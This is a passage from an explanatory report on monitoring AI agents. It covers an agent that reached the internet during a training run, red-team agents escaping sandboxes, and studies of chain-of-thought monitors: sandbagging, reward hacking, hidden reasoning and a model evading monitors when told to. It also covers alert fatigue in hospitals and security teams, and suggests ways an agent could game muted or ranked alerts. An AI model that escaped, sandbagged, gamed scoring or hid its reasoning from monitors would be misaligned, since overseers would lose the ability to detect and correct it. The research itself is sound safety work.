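OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, and the known harm was slight. Its safety case, the argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. Only the second assumption held, and an agent with a more harmful plan could have done a great deal of damage in the two and a half hours before staff stopped the run.

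The company then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it fixed the gap and tested its defences. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that this was the second such pause in less than three months. Kahn also reports that the research organisation Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. If this is confirmed, it matters whether OpenAI's monitors flagged the attempt or outsiders noticed it first, as with Hugging Face.

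OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after changing its monitoring and shutdown systems. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its defences, and they escaped sandboxes and reached the internet through weaknesses that the company then fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as concluding that the tests had turned up no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This doesn't rule out routes that take more effort, or easy routes that the monitors would notice. If agents took one of those easy routes, safety would depend on the shutdown working better than it did in September.

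METR and Redwood have since reported that, in a pilot review earlier in 2026, they found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

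## Monitors that read a model's reasoning

OpenAI's belief that its present monitor would have caught the Hugging Face breach depends on the agents having written openly about the attack. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) points out that such a monitor is an effective safeguard only while models keep reasoning in a form it can use. Monitorability is how well a monitor can work out, from what a model writes and does, whether the model is misbehaving. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues), a paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called monitorability a new and fragile opportunity. A little over a year later, all three companies had reported signs that it was weakening in their most powerful models.

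### What reasoning reveals that actions don't

A model may give a wrong answer by mistake or on purpose, to hide what it knows (sandbagging). In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues told a model that its developers would not deploy it if they discovered it had advanced cybersecurity knowledge. In one run, the model wrote in its reasoning, "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." A monitor that saw only the answer could not have told this apart from an honest mistake.

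OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that a model may state a bad intention in its reasoning because of how developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the results, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the score depends only on the final answer, stating a bad intention in the reasoning doesn't lower it. The training also favours reasoning that helps the model reach a good answer, so the text tends to contain steps the model actually uses.

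This explanation covers only harmful acts that require some planning. *Monitoring Monitorability* includes tasks in which the tools are broken and the model can misbehave by falsely claiming that it finished the job. A lie like that needs no planning, and the monitors missed real cases of it. In the other tests of misbehaviour, the researchers looked for misses and found only cases that were probably mislabelled.

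A monitor can fail even when a task requires written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) treats necessity as a matter of degree. Two earlier experiments had found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability on tasks that a model couldn't do without reasoning, but at least one of them very likely used tasks where the need for reasoning was near its strongest. The new paper reports failures on tasks where the need was weaker but reasoning was still required.

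The reasoning doesn't have to be a complete record of what the model computed. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips "2 × 2 = 4" while doing a long multiplication. A monitor that knows the same fact can still follow the reasoning. Problems arise when the text leaves out or disguises something the monitor needs. Davies and Bearman describe three ways this can happen. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it, produce text that helps its internal computation without describing it, or hide information in its choice of words (steganography).

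### When the monitor's verdict becomes a penalty

A developer whose monitor can detect bad intentions could naturally go on to lower the model's score whenever the monitor flags them. The best-known warning against this comes from OpenAI's March 2025 experiment, which Baker and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Monitoring the chain of thought helped catch reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. But penalising the content of the reasoning, as Davies and Bearman summarise the finding, pressures a model to hide its bad intentions rather than change its behaviour.

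The penalty can do this because it applies only when the monitor flags something. A model can avoid it either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it, and training favours the second if cheating still earns a high score.

Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and the monitor flags 90 of them. After the model is trained with the penalty, the monitor flags only 10. The model may now cheat on only 11 tasks, with the monitor still catching about 90% of them. Or it may still cheat on 100 tasks, but its reasoning reveals the cheating in only 10. Alerts fall by 89% in both cases, but in the second case undetected cheats rise from 10 to 90. The developer can't tell from the number of alerts which case has occurred.

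### Three kinds of test and one score

To notice such a change, a developer has to measure monitorability directly. OpenAI's suite contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each one, a model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The true answer is hard to know, and Guan and colleagues use three methods to establish it.

In an intervention test, the researchers change one thing and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, they ask the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that a Stanford professor favours D. If the model picks D more often with the hint, the monitor should be able to find the hint's influence in the reasoning.

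A process test uses problems with only a few known routes to the right answer. Experts list the routes, and when the answer is correct, the monitor has to find evidence that the model took one of them. In an outcome-property test, the result proves what the model did. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the model's program still passes every test, the model must have cheated.

The suite scores monitors with a measure called g-mean squared:

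g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false positive rate)

Because the score is a product, a monitor that flags nearly everything or nearly nothing can't do well. The table includes Monitors A and B from the invented company with 1,000,000 actions a day.

| | Detection rate | False positive rate | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flags everything** | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| **Flags nothing** | 0% | 0% | 0 |
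| **Tosses a coin** | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| **Monitor A** | 90% | 1% | 0.89 |
| **Monitor B** | 60% | 0.04% | 0.60 |

The researchers chose this measure because neither rate depends on how often the model misbehaves, and they want to compare models that misbehave at different rates. Precision would fall whenever a model misbehaved less often, even if its reasoning stayed just as revealing.

The same property makes the score a poor guide for choosing a monitor. At the company's base rate of 1 in 10,000, under 1% of Monitor A's alerts are real and the staff find far more harmful actions with Monitor B, yet A scores much higher. Guan and colleagues didn't adjust their monitors to a fixed false positive rate on ordinary traffic, and left that for later work. They report anecdotally that false alarms from similar monitors haven't been a big obstacle on OpenAI's internal coding traffic.

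Process tests are also more lenient than the formula suggests. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model took a wrong route, so there are no clear negatives, and the researchers set the false positive rate to zero. A monitor that always answered yes would therefore score a perfect 1. The researchers guard against this with a separate set of hand-written false cases.

Intervention tests have a different weakness. They can overstate how well a monitor detects a hint's influence. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model guessing among four options picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint therefore accounts for at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71% of the D answers, and a monitor that flags that many gets full marks for detection. But in the example the hint actually caused 94% of the D answers, so the monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced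 answers without losing marks. The minimum is close to the true share when the model rarely gives the hinted answer without the hint, so the researchers recommend open-ended questions.

### What the tests found

Monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. OpenAI found a few cases in its own training runs where text in the final response fooled the monitor, apparently because the model had written it to get a better score. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier to avoid this kind of problem.

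Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore get similar ability and better monitorability by replacing a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer, but the smaller model costs more to run. OpenAI calls this extra cost a monitorability tax. OpenAI could also learn more about a finished run by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". The model's reasoning before it replied helped the monitor more than the reply did.

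Guan and colleagues examined two large reinforcement learning runs and found no clear lasting damage to monitorability, although it dipped in the middle of one. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at following the reasoning of other OpenAI models and so overstate their monitorability relative to competitors' models.

A fall in the score isn't always a real loss either. In one of those training runs, the sandbagging score dropped near the end. The later paper by Guan and colleagues found that the model had almost stopped sandbagging by then, so the monitor had to explain wrong answers that were mostly due to chance. The researchers now use one part of the samples to check that the intervention had an effect and the rest to calculate the score. With this change, the test returns "too little data" in such cases instead of a lower score.

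### How training makes reasoning less informative

Guan and colleagues also trained two models to hide their reasoning, to test whether the suite would detect the concealment. They rewarded one model for writing reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability fell sharply, mainly because it wrote far less. By the later stages, some of its reasoning was a single filler word such as "Weasel".

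The researchers penalised the other model only for mentioning three topics, one of which was reward hacking. Its score fell slightly on one of the 13 evaluations and held up on the rest. This suggests that narrow pressure doesn't necessarily teach a model to hide things in general, but the reassurance is limited. The drop came on the evaluation that uses impossible coding tasks to test for reward hacking, which was one of the penalised topics. The researchers also suspect that the effect was small because the three topics seldom came up in training.

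Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite four more studies in which pressure from a monitor made reasoning less informative. They then show that this can also happen when no monitor is used in training. They trained three models on tasks whose scoring contradicted the instructions. One task set a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. Another asked for a fair comparison of two responses but rewarded favoring the one from Google's Gemini. A third rewarded programs that passed only some of the tests. For comparison, they trained the same models with correct scoring.

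The models trained with faulty scoring exploited it in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the exploits. In the word-limit task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. The training had changed their behavior without encouraging them to mention the change in their reasoning.

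Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to have a language model examine high- and low-scoring attempts, guess what the scoring actually rewards, and add that description to the prompt during training. Models trained this way began to write things like "We need to produce buggy solution", and the monitorability score rose by 0.24 or 0.42 on average, depending on which of two versions of it they used. The remedy makes the cheating visible but doesn't stop it. The experiment was also deliberately extreme, because the scoring rewarded the wrong behaviour every time, while a real flaw may reward it only occasionally.

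Ordinary training settings may also affect whether a model's reasoning matches what it does. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which a model learned to exploit its tests. The reasoning matched the model's actions in the run without a KL penalty, a common setting that keeps a model close to its starting behaviour, but not in the run with one. The researchers describe the work as preliminary, and two runs aren't enough to settle the question.

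### Reasoning that developers graded by accident

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had unintentionally put pressure on its models' reasoning during training. It often uses a language model to score the record of a task, and in parts of the training of several recent models, this grader could see the chain of thought. A model might therefore have received a lower score because of what it wrote there. OpenAI discovered this when it built a system to detect such mistakes and ran it on past training.

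Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's case that the accidental grading did little harm. OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of its findings and added answers to the reviewer's most important questions. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measured difference in the scores they gave. G-mean squared also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training with a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and saw no effect on the score.

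The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, judging that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining 20% comes from effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. Graders with slightly different prompts may already disagree about 3% of the time, so the comparison would not reveal this penalty. The model could learn to leave out that one subject while the rest of its reasoning, and its monitorability score, stayed the same.

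In this scenario, the penalty would apply to 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or about 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) That could still be a lot of training. If the whole run used ten trillion tokens (fragments of words), as the reviewer guesses, the penalty would affect 150 million of them. OpenAI had run experiments to find out how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. In all but one, the grading affected more samples than it had in the training of any released model. The reviewer found these experiments convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but a rare admission of bad motives might disappear faster.

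The reviewer put the chance of such suppression at perhaps 3%. Even if it happened, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, because the model would have to reason through its plan. The greater loss would be early evidence of a bad motive, which the developer could have studied before the model acted on it.

The review also says that OpenAI's case would not convince a reader who suspected the company of selecting favourable evidence. Outsiders do have trouble checking such claims. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised Anthropic for the same error, which affected 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models, and applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in avoiding it. OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the error too.

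### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter, less informative reasoning, and sometimes almost none. Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. When it reasoned at greater length, it was nearly as monitorable as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though its reasoning remained less revealing in a few tests.

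Astra also has much more control than earlier models over what its reasoning looks like. OpenAI had described earlier models' poor control as reassuring for safety, because a model that can't shape its reasoning can't easily deceive a monitor that reads it. Much of that reassurance doesn't apply to Astra. When OpenAI told it to underperform without being noticed, it could do so even against monitors built to detect this.

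Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so it measures the model's ability to evade them rather than its tendency to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a hard task inside innocent-looking text, so evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs little reasoning. OpenAI also expects a monitor that sees only actions to catch many kinds of highly destructive behaviour. Sandbagging is harder to catch from actions alone because they look like those of a less able model.

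OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct grading pressure on Astra's reasoning. If so, avoiding the mistake it made with earlier models was not enough to preserve monitorability. The company is still investigating why Astra gained so much control, but is quite confident that changes to the model's architecture aren't the reason.

Outside experts still worry about Astra's architecture. According to media reports that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed, Astra uses a "looped transformer", a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning internally. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the precedent it sets, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI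 to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

OpenAI released Astra because its other tests suggested that the model respects safety restrictions better than Sol does. The company says it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond an unstated limit unless it has new ways to show that a model behaves well. Davies and Bearman infer from the release that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitorability. They want developers to give qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning and to publish how readable and faithful it is, how much misbehaviour the monitor misses, and how much the reasoning helps the monitor. None of the three leading developers reports all of this, and their methods differ too much for easy comparison.

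### Whether to train on what the monitor finds

The argument for keeping the monitor out of training is that its verdicts remain independent evidence. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought. A developer that follows this policy can still respond to an alert by correcting its cause. For instance, after an agent tried to get around an "Access is denied" error, OpenAI rewrote the instructions that had encouraged the attempt. A developer can also repair a flawed scoring rule, and neither remedy rewards the model for leaving its intentions out of its reasoning.

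Under this policy, the developer gives up the most direct way to correct a fault that it can plainly see. The policy is also hard to follow strictly. *Monitoring Monitorability* acknowledges that deliberative alignment, one of OpenAI's safety training methods, includes a step that puts some pressure on the content of the reasoning, and that pressure on final answers can also affect the reasoning. Even choosing the version of a model with the fewest alerts mildly selects for reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag, though far less than scoring millions of attempts during training does.

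The argument for training on the verdicts is that harm comes from a model's actions, not its reasoning, so a large improvement in behaviour could justify some loss of visibility. The small effect of penalising three topics gives this view some support. So does the fact that reasoning can become less informative even when nobody trains against it, because a developer that avoids such training may lose visibility anyway. The loss would also matter less to a developer that doesn't depend on reasoning monitors, and Redwood noted that Anthropic's risk report relied little on them.

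The value of training on a monitor's verdicts depends on how many harmful actions go undetected, which is the number of harmful actions multiplied by the miss rate. If training lowers the detection rate from 90% to 50%, the miss rate rises from 10% to 50%, so harmful actions must fall by 80% to keep the undetected number the same. If they fell from 100 to 40, the undetected number would double from 10 to 20, even though the fall would look like a success.

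A developer can make this calculation only if it can count harmful actions without relying on the monitor. It can do so for cheating on impossible tasks, where a passing result proves that the model cheated. But when a model has a hidden motive it hasn't yet acted on, its reasoning may be the only evidence. Mistakes are also hard to undo, because developers train new models partly on the output of old ones, and a habit of leaving things out of the reasoning could pass from one model to the next.

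For these reasons, the case for keeping the monitor out of training seems stronger at present, at least for developers who rely on it to detect serious misbehaviour. Training against one monitor and holding another in reserve would only partly solve the problem. The reserve monitor would help if the model had learned to fool the first one, but neither monitor can read incriminating reasoning that the model no longer writes down. Monitors that read a model's internal activity, like OpenAI's newer classifiers, don't depend on what the model writes.

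## Too many alerts in hospitals, public health and security teams

Hospitals, public-health agencies and network security teams used automated alerts long before AI agents existed. Studies of those alerts measure things that AI developers seldom report, such as how many alerts staff receive and whether an alert contains anything they didn't already know.

### Ranking public-health data instead of raising alerts

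The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University collects public-health data such as cases, hospitalisations and deaths. Three reviewers check up to 5 million data points a day for outbreaks and reporting errors. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group first tried ordinary alerts. Software compared each new value with recent values in the same series and raised an alert if the difference was too large. This produced tens of thousands of alerts a day, which gave the reviewers little reason to keep checking them. Grouping the alerts didn't help, because nobody knew in advance whether to group them by region, source or type of data, and the wrong grouping hid important changes.

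The reviewers abandoned the alerts and browsed the data by hand for 120 weeks. They chose where to look by intuition, for example from what they had heard on the news. They found one or two events per session. Over-monitoring had led directly to under-monitoring, since the reviewers missed important events, especially in smaller regions.

When the alerts looked unremarkable, reviewers couldn't tell whether the day was calm or someone had set the thresholds badly. Engineers could retune the thresholds, but they did so to match what reviewers expected, so the alerts mostly caught familiar problems.

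The group's new system ranks data series from most to least unusual, without a cut-off. It scores each data point by how far it departs from the method's prediction for that series. The scores are comparable across places even though the raw numbers aren't, so a county that jumps from 5 cases to 25 can rank above a city that goes from 5,000 to 5,500. Reviewers start at the top and stop when the rows no longer seem worth their time. They can also filter out data that scores highly for uninteresting reasons, such as a series that its provider no longer maintains.

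In a three-month trial, reviewers recorded 54 times as many events per minute as they had by manual browsing, and up to 49 in one session. Manual browsing had already replaced the alerts, so this figure doesn't measure the gain over alert-based methods, though the paper presents it that way. The full system was five or six times as fast (the paper gives both figures) as an earlier version that showed the ranked list on a bare page. Ranking alone was therefore probably about ten times as fast as browsing, and the better interface accounted for the rest of the gain.

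Joshi and colleagues measured speed but not a miss rate, so the trial doesn't show what share of real outbreaks the reviewers found. Some of the extra events may be minor ones that reviewers wouldn't have bothered to record when recording took longer. The trial also had only three reviewers, who used each version of the system in turn, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

Ranking also leaves a threshold in place, which the reviewer sets each day by deciding how far down the list to read. This suits a team with a fixed amount of time, but a tired reviewer who stops early raises the threshold without anyone recording it. If the ranking is based on wrong expectations, the top of the list will look unremarkable even on a day with serious problems.

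### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes medical-records software, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. The model alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospitalisations (7%). The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases.

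| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sepsis** | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| **No sepsis** | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| **Total** | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The detection rate was therefore 33% and the precision 12%. Alerting on a random 18% of patients would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model did less than twice as well as chance. Moving the threshold could have reduced either missed cases or false alarms only by increasing the other.

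Many of the correct alerts were also of little use, because only 183 concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to examine about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could clearly have improved.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. The company had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.63 at Michigan. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to differences in how Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and counted it as starting when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after the intervention.

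A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients found that the model was least accurate early on, when its predictions were most needed. The AUROC was 0.87 with predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 with only the predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than chance, with only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. According to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model was probably picking up signs in the records that doctors already suspected sepsis.

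### Alerts during the pandemic

An alert threshold that staff find manageable may produce too many alerts when the patients change. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained about the volume.

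The study didn't measure accuracy, and the model may have been responding correctly, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if more of the alerts were justified, the nurses had no more time to deal with them.

### What changed in the second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. It outperformed the original at every site. It did nearly as well when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, so it gives staff new information more often than the original did. It caught cases a median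 of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians did.

At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. Those thresholds ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases, or raise far more alerts, than it expected.

The 60% detection rate also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases began in that hour without one, so these patients had no usable score before they became ill. Counting them as misses lowers the rate there from 60% to 42%. The figures also exclude patients with sepsis whom nobody tested or treated, because the study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics.

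As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used the original version, while 95 used the new one.

### Muting repeated alerts

The four-site study recommends silencing further alerts about a patient for a period after the first, and estimates that an eight-hour silence would substantially reduce the number of alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint about three hospitals near Boston, found a serious drawback to this. They ran the new model without showing its scores to staff and evaluated it in several ways:

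| | AUROC | Precision | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest score for each patient** | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| **Every prediction, over the next 8 hours** | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |
| **Every prediction, with alerts muted for 8 hours after each one** | 0.53 | Not reported | Not reported |

For patients with sepsis, the first row uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and leaves out earlier false alarms. The second row includes false alarms whenever they occur, so it is closer to what a nurse experiences. An agent monitor's false-alarm rate similarly depends on whether the developer counts actions or whole sessions.

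Muting made the results worse because alerts and sepsis both tend to occur early. In the first two hours, 13.6% of predictions were high enough for an alert, compared with 2% to 3% later, and 72% of sepsis cases began within twelve hours of admission. A false alarm in the first hour mutes the model until the ninth. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, so muting suppresses the later, correct alert.

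The muted alert may not matter if a nurse watches the patient closely after the first one, but if the nurse dismisses the first as a false alarm, nobody gets a second warning. Tuttle and colleagues tested a version that hadn't been tuned for their hospitals. Tuning would probably improve the figures, but it wouldn't change how muting works.

### How security teams measure alert fatigue

Security operations centres are teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. *Cry Wolf* (2020) reports that often more than 95% of alerts from intrusion-detection systems are false alarms, and cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms common. It adds that few controlled experiments have tested this on security analysts. *CORTEX* (2025) recounts the usual cautionary example, in which attackers succeeded against the retailer Target despite alerts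 from a security vendor's product.

A survey by Ndichu and colleagues defines alert fatigue by three measures: the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly judge malicious, the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, and the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Fatigue exists when at least one of these exceeds what the organisation will tolerate.

These measures would detect an overwhelmed team whose queue keeps growing. They can miss an analyst who has stopped paying attention. Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive, ten of them real, and compare a careful analyst with one who dismisses everything:

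| | Careful analyst | Dismisses everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Real alerts recognised** | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| **Harmless alerts judged malicious** | 50 of 990 | 0 of 990 |
| **Alerts without a decision** | 0 | 0 |
| **Correct decisions** | 94.8% | 99.0% |

An analyst whose results moved from the first column to the second during a shift would appear to be improving. The team would see the problem in the analyst's hit rate, which it can calculate only for alerts it knows to be real.

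### Which remedies have worked outside the laboratory

Of the 87 core studies in the survey, only nine used real alerts or working security teams, and six of those were peer-reviewed tests of a remedy. The rest relied on public test sets, simulations or small samples. The survey's authors disclose that they had worked on four of the six, and they left the grading of those papers to colleagues who had not.

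The best-supported remedies reduce or group alerts before analysts see them. One system, DeepCASE, groups alerts by the events that led up to them, so an analyst can judge a whole group at once. It cut the workload by about 90% and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. A second system, tested at a single organisation, recognised 99.6% of the most critical alerts with almost no false positives. A third cut false positives by 53%, but nobody checked whether the reduction lasted. None of these results shows that analysts went on to recognise more real attacks, which is the purpose of reducing alert fatigue.

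Evidence for other remedies is weaker. Risk-based alerting adds up suspicious signs for each user or machine and raises an alert only when the total is high enough. It is popular with vendors, but few peer-reviewed studies have evaluated commercial versions. In Microsoft's own trial of an AI assistant, 149 novice analysts worked 26% faster and were 7% more accurate, but the trial was unblinded and no outside group has repeated it.

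A team can also let software close alerts automatically. *CORTEX* mentions AACT, a system that learns to do this by imitating analysts' past decisions, and reports few misses. The risk is that the software will also learn the mistakes analysts made when they were tired. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) concludes that existing automated approaches have not reliably kept both missed attacks and unnecessary escalations low.

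Teams under pressure also use workarounds, such as rules that suppress whole categories of alerts. Each rule may have been sensible when it was written, but *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exclusions accumulate and persist. Ndichu and colleagues warn that skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots.

### What carries over to AI agents

Ranking should transfer well to reviews of finished agent sessions if scores are comparable across different kinds of work, as Delphi's are across counties. Reviewers would also have to accept that unusual actions are often harmless and that harmful ones can look routine.

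Four health systems needed thresholds from 14 to 37 to reach the same detection rate, so two companies with different agents and tasks should expect to need different thresholds too. A new agent model could also change the volume of alerts suddenly, as COVID-19 did, so a developer should check the alert rate after every release.

Monitors of AI agents may have much less time to act than these systems do. Delphi's reviewers work through the data once a day, and the second Epic model gave a median of 2 to 10 hours' warning before patients met the criteria for sepsis. An AI agent can do serious damage in minutes or even seconds, so a monitor that has to prevent it must decide on each action as it arrives, before that action can be ranked against the rest of the day's.

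Infections also don't adapt to monitoring, though in hospitals alerts may prompt doctors to order more tests, which changes the data used to judge the model. Attackers do adapt, but security research seldom tests for it. One exception in the survey is R-CAID, a detector whose AUROC fell only from 0.99 to 0.94 against attackers who knew how it worked. An AI agent may adapt either deliberately, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes could when told to evade its monitors, or because training has favoured behaviour that the monitor doesn't flag.

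Remedies that work for patients can therefore become weaknesses. With an eight-hour mute, an agent or attacker could set off a harmless alert on purpose and then act before the mute ends. They could also fill the top of a ranked list with harmless oddities, pushing the real attack below the point where reviewers usually stop. Muting only exact repeats of an alert and reading a random sample from further down the list would make both tricks less reliable.

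AI developers can test their monitors on staged cases, an advantage over hospitals, which can't induce sepsis in patients to find out how many cases a model misses. A developer can have an agent attempt a harmful action in a sandbox and count how often the monitor and the reviewers catch it.

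## Deciding when to report a chatbot user to the police

AI companies also monitor the people who use their chatbots. When an alert suggests that a user may hurt someone, the company has to decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI faced this decision in June 2025 over a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. It banned the account but didn't contact the police. On February 10, 2026, the user, then 18, killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and died by suicide.

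### What OpenAI saw and decided

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company handled the account (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected it, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI closed the account but hadn't identified the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral.

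Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by a US law firm that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, says that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. Bereziuk's *Canadian province files lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* reports British Columbia's allegations that the reviewers found a "credible, specific risk of harm to others" and recommended a report, but that OpenAI declined to make one. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

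The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but O'Leary admits the company discovered a second account only after the shooter's name became public. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that the shooter discussed firearms, explosives, suicide and mass shootings with the chatbot between June 2025 and February 2026. According to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026), the magazine had earlier reported that ChatGPT explained how to avoid being flagged. OpenAI therefore failed both to escalate the case after detecting the first account and to connect the second account to the first.

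A referral might not have prevented the attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny* reports that the police already knew about the shooter's mental health problems, and had removed guns from the home and later returned them. A report about the chats might have made them look again, or might have added little to what they knew.

### Why each decision needs its own threshold

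According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software scans activity for signs of harm, and trained staff read what it flags in context. They can dismiss a case or ban the user, and they pass a small number of cases on for deeper investigation. If the conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police.

A mistake does more harm at each step. A wrong flag takes up a reviewer's time and exposes a private conversation to a stranger. A wrong ban takes away someone's account, but the user can appeal. A wrong referral can bring police to the user's door, which an appeal can't undo. OpenAI can therefore be right to ban a user on evidence too weak to justify calling the police.

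To see what different thresholds would do, suppose that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and that one in 10 million of them, or 120 people, is planning serious violence. If OpenAI reported one in every 100,000 harmless users to the police, it would report about 12,000 harmless people. The table compares that looser rule with a strict one. All the figures are assumptions, and nobody has published real ones for these steps.

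| | Planning violence | Harmless | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All users** | 120 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| **Flagged by software** | 100 | 1,200,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
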